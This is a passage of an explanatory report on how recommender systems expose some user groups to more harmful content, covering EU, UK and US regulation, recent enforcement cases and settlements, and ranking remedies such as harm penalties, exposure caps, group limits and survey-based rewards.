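The EU has the most detailed rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year (Article 34). These include risks to non-discrimination, to children's rights and to physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems influence each of them. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find (Article 35). They must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (Article 38).

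Article 28 also covers smaller platforms, except those run by the smallest firms, and requires a high level of safety for minors. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to achieve this. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), recommenders should prioritize what children explicitly ask for, and platforms should test them using metrics that include fairness. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), the body of national regulators, explains that the Commission now uses the guidelines as a benchmark when it enforces Article 28.

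None of these provisions requires equality between groups. Platforms have to weigh how severe and how probable a risk is, which amounts to assessing expected harm. Under Recital 90, an introductory passage of the Act, they should also test their assumptions with the groups most affected. The DSA therefore comes closest to giving priority to the people most at risk. A gap could also raise a separate issue of non-discrimination, for instance if speakers of one language saw far more hate speech than everyone else.

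On 6 November 2026 the European Commission applied these rules to unequal harm. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", endless runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and, Martin reports, deliberately focused on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials argue that such videos do harm through repetition. TikTok can still challenge the findings, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

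In this case, the Commission comes close to demanding a limit on repetition, although it has not announced a number. In its announcement, it describes the danger as greatest for minors and vulnerable adults, but gives no figures comparing their feeds with other people's.

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment does not fill that gap. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that the assessment discusses minors and adults separately but gives one set of ratings to the whole category of "online engagement risks". It rates the risk "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. However, its main safeguard spaces out videos that the rules allow, so the number of removals does not show whether that safeguard works. Isola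 argues that the relevant evidence would be how often, and for how long, people receive runs of harmful recommendations.

Dittmer blames part of this on the DSA, which relies on platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. The European Board's July 2026 report partly supports this criticism. The Act calls for these annual reports to include best practices, but the Board described what platforms do without endorsing any of it. A vaguer rule has one advantage, since a platform cannot design its feed to sit just below an unpublished limit. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret for a similar reason.

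In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok needed to change its addictive design, including its recommender. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among the features behind July's findings against Meta. In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children.

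### The UK Online Safety Act

British law comes closest to setting a ceiling on exposure. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to use proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The limit for such content is in effect zero, but the duty concerns the design of the system, so a child seeing a single video is not automatically a breach.

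The regulator, Ofcom, explains how to comply in codes of practice that took effect in July 2025. Services whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk should keep content likely to fall into those categories out of children's feeds. They should also give less prominence to other harmful material, such as violent or hateful content, posts that stigmatise certain body types and posts that promote hopelessness. A service may use different measures if it can show they meet the same duties.

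The Act also requires services to consider children's age groups separately in their risk assessments and to take account of content that particularly affects people with a certain characteristic. But the protections cover only children, so they don't apply to an adult with an eating disorder.

### Bills and trials in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill, would create a duty of care. According to Carville, companies would have to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors' mental health, including anxiety, depression and compulsive use. Lawyers often explain reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. On that reading, KOSA would require a cheap safeguard that protects a small group from serious harm, but would not require a platform to equalize exposure across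 groups.

The House of Representatives removed the duty from its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, because of concerns about free speech. It passed the package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA with the duty included, but the two chambers would still have to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

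The constitutional concern is serious but may not apply to every feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be protected speech. It left open whether that protection extends to algorithms that respond solely to user behavior. A greedy policy is closer to that kind of algorithm than a feed arranged by editors is.

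Courts are applying older laws. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. Such cases depend on whether a company deceived people or harmed a particular person, so a measured gap is useful mainly as evidence that the company knew who was in danger. TikTok has also settled a case with Alabama, but EU officials told reporters that their own action goes deeper into the recommendation system than the settlement does.

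### Does any law require figures by group?

| Law or bill | Closest standard | Figures by group |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, in force | Priority to people most at risk | None on harm exposure |
| UK Online Safety Act, in force | A ceiling near zero for children, for the worst content | None automatically, but Ofcom can demand data |
| KOSA, a Senate bill | Reasonable limits on expected harm to minors | Prevalence by language, in the 2025 version |

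The DSA requires some breakdowns, but for other purposes. Advertisement archives must state how many people an advertisement reached in each member state, and platforms must report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language. Neither figure shows which users see the most harmful content. In Britain, Ofcom can require certain large services to report how many users are likely to have encountered content harmful to children. KOSA, as introduced in 2025, would make large platforms publish, by language, the prevalence of content linked to each kind of harm. This could show a gap between English and Spanish speakers, but not whether depressed teenagers see more of this content than healthy ones.

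Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers approved by a national regulator can request a platform's data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* mentions preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to public data. Similar failings contributed to the first fine under the DSA, which X received that December.

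A researcher could use Article 40 to request data on exposure to harmful content by stated age or language, because platforms record both. If the researcher asked for exposure by illness, the platform could truthfully answer that it has no such data, and the researcher would have to link survey responses to the platform's logs, as Meta did.

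## Changing the policy to reduce the gap

Remedies for an exposure gap range from slightly adjusting the scores to using a new reward, and some let users choose their feed. They differ in how they work, how much they reduce engagement and how they fail.

### A penalty on predicted harm

The smallest change keeps the ranking and lowers the scores of items that a detector considers harmful:

new score = predicted reward − λ × predicted chance of harm

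λ is the amount of reward the platform will give up to avoid showing one harmful item. The table applies this rule to the two-group model with varying items, assuming the detector is never wrong.

| Penalty λ | Harmful share, A | Harmful share, B | Difference in points | Ratio | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 53 | 4.4 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 50.0% | 43 | 7.5 | 0.7% |
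| 0.10 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 29 | 14 | 2.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 7 | 50 | 4.0% |

Each increase in the penalty reduces both groups' exposure to harmful items and narrows the difference between them. But the ratio rises, because most of the harmful items that group A sees rank only just above ordinary ones, and a penalty removes those first. An auditor who had agreed to judge the change by the ratio alone would have to call it a failure.

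A small penalty of 0.05 cuts harmful content from 21% of all views to 11%, and the platform loses only 0.7% of its clicks. A real platform may lose none. When Facebook cut the scores of borderline nudity for heavily exposed users, those users' other interactions rose slightly.

The main weakness is the detector. Suppose two language groups both have B's tastes, so 69% of each group's feed is harmful, and the platform sets λ at 0.20. If the detector catches 80% of harmful items in the first language and 40% in the second, the harmful share falls to 19% in the first group and 44% in the second. Both groups are better off, but the remedy has created a gap of 25 percentage points between them.

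A penalty also works poorly when an item harms only some viewers. In the earlier example, the system shows the weight-loss video to everyone because group A likes it. A penalty above 0.07 would protect group B, but it would also take the video away from A and lose the platform 19% of its clicks. The system can't penalise the video for B alone unless it can tell the groups apart.

### Caps and spacing

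A fixed penalty applies equally to the first diet video of the evening and the fortieth. A cap limits how many items of one kind a user sees in a stated period. In the same model, a cap of 20 harmful items per 100 would bring B's harmful share down from 69% to 20% and leave A's at about 16%. It would reduce clicks by about 1.6% if the system simply stopped showing harmful items after the twentieth. A penalty large enough to bring B down to 20% would reduce clicks by 2.9%, because it would also remove nearly all the harmful items from A's feed. The cap therefore protects the most exposed users while losing fewer clicks, but the penalty does more to reduce harmful views overall.

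A softer version spaces similar items out. X already lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and a platform can do the same by subject:

new score = predicted reward × 0.8ᵏ

where k is the number of similar items among the last ten. In the first two-group model, a harmful item earns 0.35 from B and an ordinary one 0.30. After one harmful item, the next scores only 0.28, so B sees one harmful item in every eleven instead of nothing else. But someone who clicks on harmful items 40% of the time would see two in eleven, because the second still scores 0.32. A discount of this kind gives the least protection to the people who respond most strongly, which is a reason to combine it with a fixed cap.

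Spacing also limits the share of harmful videos in a feed, but not the total number a person sees. At one harmful video in ten, someone who watches 500 videos a day still sees 50. The rule also depends on how well the system groups similar videos. If it treats sadness, loneliness and breakups as separate subjects and allows each one video in ten, three in ten videos can still be despairing. If it groups all videos about eating disorders together, the cap will also limit those that support recovery.

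Evidence on how well spacing works is scarce, and the results of TikTok's test of its safeguard are not public.

### Limits on each group's exposure

A platform that knows its users' groups can write the limit into the optimisation problem. It looks for the policy that will

maximise average reward, subject to H(A) ≤ L and H(B) ≤ L

where H is the harmful share of a group's feed and L is the limit. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn each limit into a price. The system starts with no penalty for either group, measures exposure, and adjusts:

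new penalty for a group = old penalty + step × (H − L), but never below zero

This penalty is a *Lagrange multiplier*, scaled for the size of the group. With L at 20% and a step of 0.2, B's penalty rises from 0 to 0.098, then 0.121 and 0.129, while B's exposure falls from 69% to 31%, 24% and 22%. The penalty settles at 0.134, where B's exposure is exactly 20%. A's penalty stays at zero because A is never over the limit.

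It matters a great deal whether the platform limits exposure itself or only the gap.

| Rule | Harmful share, A | Harmful share, B | Difference in points | Share of all views | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 69.1% | 53 | 21% | None |
| Penalty of 0.134 for everyone | 1.0% | 20% | 19 | 3% | 2.9% |
| Neither group above 20% | 15.9% | 20% | 4 | 16% | 1.0% |
| Difference of at most 20 points | 18.1% | 38.1% | 20 | 20% | 0.4% |

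In the last row, A sees more harmful content than before. The system can meet a limit on the difference in exposure by lowering B's exposure or raising A's, and the optimal solution does some of each, in effect giving harmful items in A's feed a small bonus. This is the levelling-down problem, and it arises without anyone intending it. A platform that wants a smaller gap should therefore limit each group's exposure, or at least forbid any increase.

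Group limits have other weaknesses. They require group labels, and proxy labels introduce errors. Using a different penalty for each group may count as discrimination. B could also satisfy the rule with an average of 20% even if a fifth of its members saw only harmful content and the rest saw none, so the platform would still need a cap for each user.

### Worst-group objectives

A *worst-group objective* drops the fixed limit and tries to improve the result of whichever group is doing worst:

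maximise the smallest of U(A), U(B), …

where U is how well the policy serves a group. In training, the system gives more weight to the worst-off group's data, retrains, checks which group is now worst off, and repeats.

Everything depends on how the platform measures U. If it uses clicks, A is the worst-off group in the model, with an average reward of 0.31 against B's 0.37, and the system will work to improve A's feed. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study a version that protects the worst-off individual. They divide the value each user gets by the most that user could get:

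U(i) = value of user i's recommendations / value of user i's favourite item

Without other constraints, the best policy shows each user their favourite item, which gives everyone a score of 1. If "value" means the chance of a click, this is the greedy policy that filled B's feed with harmful items. A worst-group objective can help B only if U subtracts harm, as the net-benefit measure in the previous section does.

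Some versions work without group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues, who showed that a badly served group can shrink as its members leave, proposed training only on users whose loss is above a threshold and squaring the excess. This gives the most weight to the worst-served users, whatever their group. But some users may have a high loss because their data are wrong or their behaviour is erratic, and training will then focus on fitting noise.

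### Planning for changing tastes

The remedies so far don't account for changes in a user's taste. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) ask what a platform should recommend if each item a person consumes changes what they want next. Three of the six researchers worked at Meta.

Their platform never recommends anything harmful. At each step, the user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and picks from everything available elsewhere, including harmful items. A vector u describes the user's taste and a vector v describes each item, and the item's appeal is e^(v·u), which is large when the two point the same way. Then

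chance of a click = S / (S + c)

chance of harm = (1 − chance of a click) × (appeal of all harmful items / appeal of all items)

where S is the total appeal of the recommended items and c sets how readily people ignore recommendations. The platform maximises

chance of a click − λ × chance of harm

Chee and colleagues prove that if tastes never change, the ordinary ranking is the best policy for every λ. In that case, the platform can reduce harm only by keeping people from looking elsewhere, which it does by showing them the items they are most likely to click on. Adding a harm term to the platform's objective would therefore not change the ranking.

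That stops being true when tastes move. In the model, they do so according to

next u = β × u₀ + α × v + (1 − α − β) × u

Here u₀ is the user's underlying taste, v is the item just consumed, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. A clickable film that resembles harmful films now has a hidden drawback, because watching it moves the user's taste towards the harmful ones.

Under a fixed policy, taste can come to rest where the pulls balance:

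resting u = (β × u₀ + Σ p(v) × α(v) × v) / (β + Σ p(v) × α(v))

The sums run over all items, and p(v) is the chance that the user picks item v. That chance depends on the resting taste, so the equation can't be solved directly. A computer can start with a guess, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. The researchers prove that this always leads to a single answer if the item vectors are short enough. They add that rescaling the vectors can always satisfy this condition, but rescaling also weakens the pull of each item consumed, so it changes the model. In their simulations, however, every user's taste settled at the predicted point.

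An obvious way to find a good policy is to rank for the user's current taste, let the taste settle, rank again, and so on. This can do arbitrarily badly, because each round treats taste as fixed and therefore ignores λ. Chee and colleagues instead calculate how a small change in the policy would move the resting taste:

total effect of a change = direct effect + effect through the resting taste

They adjust the policy in whichever direction improves the total, and repeat.

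They tested this on film ratings, using the 100 most-rated films and 100 users in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if it had a "severe" rating in IMDb's parental guide for any of five categories, including violence and nudity. They set λ at 100, so avoiding one harmful choice was worth 100 clicks. The table compares planning with repeated re-ranking, the method closest to what a platform does when it retrains.

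| Genre | Clicks, re-ranking | Clicks, planning | Harmful choices, re-ranking | Harmful choices, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.4% | 81.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 66.6% | 67.6% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 68.4% | 71.7% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 66.2% | 64.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Science fiction | 74.2% | 81.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

Planning reduced harmful choices by up to a third and usually increased clicks, but it had no effect for fantasy films. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is in the combined objective, measured against recommending films at random, which no platform does.

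The study's figures give some indication of inequality between individual users, although it does not compare groups. The standard deviation of harmful choices across users fell in four genres and stayed the same in fantasy. In comedy, it fell from 1.5 percentage points to 0.6, so users' risks became much more alike.

The ratings are real, but the model simulates users' reactions, and the planner knows that model exactly. A real platform would have to guess how fast tastes change, and a wrong guess would reduce the benefit. Planning also had less of an advantage when harmful films influenced users' tastes more strongly relative to other films. If some people are especially susceptible to that influence, planning may help them least. In reviewing earlier work, the paper mentions that some researchers regard recommendations that shift people's preferences as manipulation. This method is open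 to that objection because it shifts preferences on purpose, but a greedy policy also shifts them, without anyone choosing the direction.

### A different reward

All these methods correct a reward that still consists of engagement. A platform can instead build the reward from what people say about items afterwards, or from judgements of quality. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by experts working with the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends optimising for long-term value to users. It argues that today's default feeds and chronological feeds are not the only options.

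A simple version asks a sample of users whether an item was worth their time and trains a model to predict the answer:

score = chance of a click × chance that the user will call it worthwhile

Suppose people in B click on 35% of harmful items and call 20% of those they click worthwhile. They click on 30% of ordinary items and call 60% of those worthwhile. Ranking by click rate alone puts a harmful item above an ordinary one. Multiplying the two rates gives the harmful item a score of 0.07 and the ordinary item 0.18, so the ordinary item ranks first without the system needing a harm detector.

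This works only if enough people in B answer the surveys. People who feel bad about what they watch may not answer, and platforms can ask about only a small fraction of views. If nine in ten answers about these videos come from people in A, who call 60% of them worthwhile, the average is 56%. A model that relies on this average would give the harmful item a score of 0.20 in B's feed and rank it first again. Platforms should check response rates by group and survey more people in groups that seldom reply.

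Judgements by trained raters avoid that problem, but they bring back the disagreements between raters and assign each item the same value for every user. Ranking by stated preference can also leave hostile posts in place, as the experiment by Milli and colleagues showed.

The loss of engagement can be an obstacle inside the company even when its leaders accept it. In a later commentary on platforms' designs, KGI notes that employees' performance measures are often tied closely to engagement. A team that improves survey answers but lowers watch time may look unsuccessful.

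### Controls for users

Platforms increasingly let people adjust their own feeds. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, reports that Meta announced in October 2026 that Facebook users could describe in their own words what they wanted to see. Meta said recommendations could change within the same session, but that the system combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what happens when the two conflict. For example, if a user's earlier lingering on diet videos has given them a scoring lead of 0.05, a request for fewer that lowers their scores by 0.04 will still leave them ahead, and the system will keep recommending them.

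Outsiders know little about the effects of such tools. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* summarises doctoral student Cameron Moy's review of the five platforms most popular with teenagers. Moy found that nine types of control were common but varied widely between platforms, and that little is known about how they alter feeds. In an earlier Mozilla Foundation survey, many YouTube users said they had tried to steer their recommendations by trial and error, with limited success.

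Even a control that works perfectly can widen a gap. Suppose 3% of A's feed and 10% of B's is initially harmful, and the control halves the harmful content in the feed of anyone who uses it.

| Who uses the control | Harmful share, A | Harmful share, B | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% | 10% | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 20% of A and 5% of B | 2.7% | 9.75% | 7.05 | 3.6 |
| 90% of both, because it is on by default | 1.65% | 5.5% | 3.85 | 3.3 |

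Whether the second row is realistic depends on who uses these tools, and platforms rarely publish that data. The row is plausible for people absorbed by the content, but people who want to escape it may use the tools more than anyone else.

### Do the settings for teenagers work?

The best recent evidence concerns whether protections work at all. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* describes a 2026 audit of 86 safety features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Researchers led by Laura Edelson set up fake teenage and adult accounts. A feature passed if it did what the company claimed and a child could realistically come across it.

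Only 35 of the 86 passed. Of the other 51, nine never appeared even when the researchers followed the company's instructions, 34 were defective or easy to get round, and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up. Twelve of the defective ones were also hard to find. According to MobileSyrup, failure rates ranged from 50% on TikTok to 73% on Snapchat. Many filters relied on lists of banned words, which users could get round by misspelling a word. TikTok is supposed to block minors' searches for material about eating disorders, but it suggested search phrases from pro-anorexia communities to a teenage account.

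Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that companies largely disputed the findings. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed its features were working as intended. Arturo Béjar, who co-wrote the study, is a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified in a trial against the company, so the team's judgments of borderline cases deserve a close look. The 86 features also include tools against bullying and late-night use, so the overall pass rate is weak evidence about recommendations in particular.

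The audit tested whether features work, not how much harmful content they keep out of feeds. BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* quotes a Meta spokesperson, responding to an earlier audit involving Edelson, as saying that teenagers placed in its protections "saw less sensitive content". The audit's findings and Meta's claim could both be true, since a filter that misses some harmful content can still remove some. Meta's statement also describes teenagers in general, while the most important group here is those who were seeing the most harmful content.

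Edelson's main lesson is that safe defaults work well, such as Instagram making new teenage accounts private. This lesson fits the last row of the table above.

The newest American measure is an option that teenagers must choose, not a default. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, while denying wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the settlement requires Meta to let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that is not personalised. Instagram introduced this option for US teenagers at the start of December, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. It will most help people whose harmful content comes from recommendations. Someone who follows accounts that promote extreme dieting will still see their posts, and the most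 absorbed users may never switch. Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, a summary of an interview with Edelson, warns that some of the changes in the settlement may not reduce harm.

California has gone further with a law that bans personalised feeds for anyone under 16 on popular platforms. Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging it in federal court, and Calvert (2026) argues in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* that the courts should block it. A ban has an advantage over Meta's switch because it doesn't depend on who opts in, but its effect on exposure depends on what replaces the personalised feed. If everyone gets the same popular posts, the system can no longer target teenagers by their clicks, but the problem of the weight-loss video remains.

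### Side effects of diversity and fairness to creators

Platforms often try to make feeds more varied, either to benefit users or to give lesser-known creators a chance. The drawbacks can affect some people more than others, even though variety seems a natural remedy for feeds that keep showing one harmful subject.

Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested two ways of diversifying film recommendations for about 1,000 users. One method replaced some of each user's top five films with others that also had acceptable predicted scores. In one test, the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user rose from 1.6% to 60.5%. The researchers used Gini coefficients to measure how unequally users retained the recommendations they would otherwise have received. The coefficient rose from 0.002 to 0.201 when based on the number of top films each user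 kept, but only from 0.0001 to 0.036 when based on predicted satisfaction.

Some users had much more of their list replaced than others, but the replacements were nearly as good by the system's estimate. Whether users would have agreed is unknown. If some items are harmful, a method that ignores harm and spreads recommendations over 60% of the catalogue will probably show users many harmful items that nobody was seeing before. A platform can prevent this by diversifying only among items that have passed a check for harm.

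Rules that guarantee items an audience can hurt users about whom the system has little data. Suppose half of a site's users love action films, half love romances, and hardly anyone likes a third film that the rule requires the system to show to someone. The system estimates a new user's taste by averaging everyone else's, so the newcomer appears lukewarm about both action and romance. Showing the newcomer the unpopular film therefore seems to do the least harm. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the system is set to maximise the worst-off user's result. In their model, poor estimates of new users' tastes make the worst-off user lose at most half of the achievable value without the rule, but can make that user lose nearly all of it with the rule.

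Their test on real data was more reassuring. They built a system to recommend computer science papers to researchers and pretended to know nothing about a tenth of the researchers. Those users got poor recommendations, but on average the rule did not make them worse. The worst-off user also lost fairly little when the system knew everyone's interests and the guarantee for papers was no more than about 90% of the strongest possible. The loss was larger when all the users had similar interests, because then there were papers that nobody wanted.

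*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* suggests that people with short histories also have a lower tolerance for unfamiliar material. The paper compares film and music recommendations at different levels of variety to find the level beyond which more variety no longer helps the system predict the user's next choice. That level was lower for users with short histories.

This is weak evidence of a burden on them. The users in the data had never seen the recommendations, so the accuracy measure doesn't count suggestions they would have enjoyed but didn't know about. The method also marks the first level at which accuracy fails to rise, and with only a few choices per person, chance will make this happen early. The advice to introduce variety gradually for new users and check their results separately is still sensible.

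### What to monitor after a change

An auditor should first check each group's exposure, including groups the remedy was not meant to help. If group A's exposure rises while the gap narrows, the platform has probably constrained the wrong quantity. The auditor should keep using the measures chosen before the change, including the share of users above the threshold.

To measure how the change affects the most exposed users, the auditor needs a fixed list of people who were heavily exposed beforehand and a comparable list from the holdout group. Exposure will fall somewhat in both groups by chance, so the remedy's effect is the difference between the two declines. The full effect may take months to appear, as the feedback loops weaken.

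The auditor must still count people who leave. In the earlier example of departures, prevalence fell by almost half because heavily exposed users had quit. The auditor can compare how many people from each list leave and record what they saw in their last weeks. Those who stay may look for the missing content through search, so the auditor also needs to measure exposure there, because a remedy achieves little if it only moves harmful views from the feed to the search page.

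The hardest problem to notice is a detector that seems to improve. Take the language group for which the detector catches 80% of harmful items, and the penalty of 0.20:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful share | 69% | 19% |
| Share the detector flags | 55% | 5% |
| Harmful items in the feed that the detector catches | 80% | 28% |

Measured with the detector, the fall is 90%, but the true fall is 72%. The penalty mostly removes items that the detector recognises, so the harmful items that remain are mainly those it misses. This discrepancy appears on the first day, with no change in the software. Over time, creators will learn new spellings and the detector will miss more. To measure the penalty's success, a platform should therefore have people label a fresh random sample of views from each group, before the change and at regular intervals after it,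 instead of using the detector that applies the penalty.

Meta's settlement offers one model for outside monitoring. The company and a committee of attorneys general will choose an independent auditor with access to raw data, internal documents and staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who welcomes the outside check but notes that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor could calculate exposure by group and follow the most exposed teenagers over time, but the results might never be made public.
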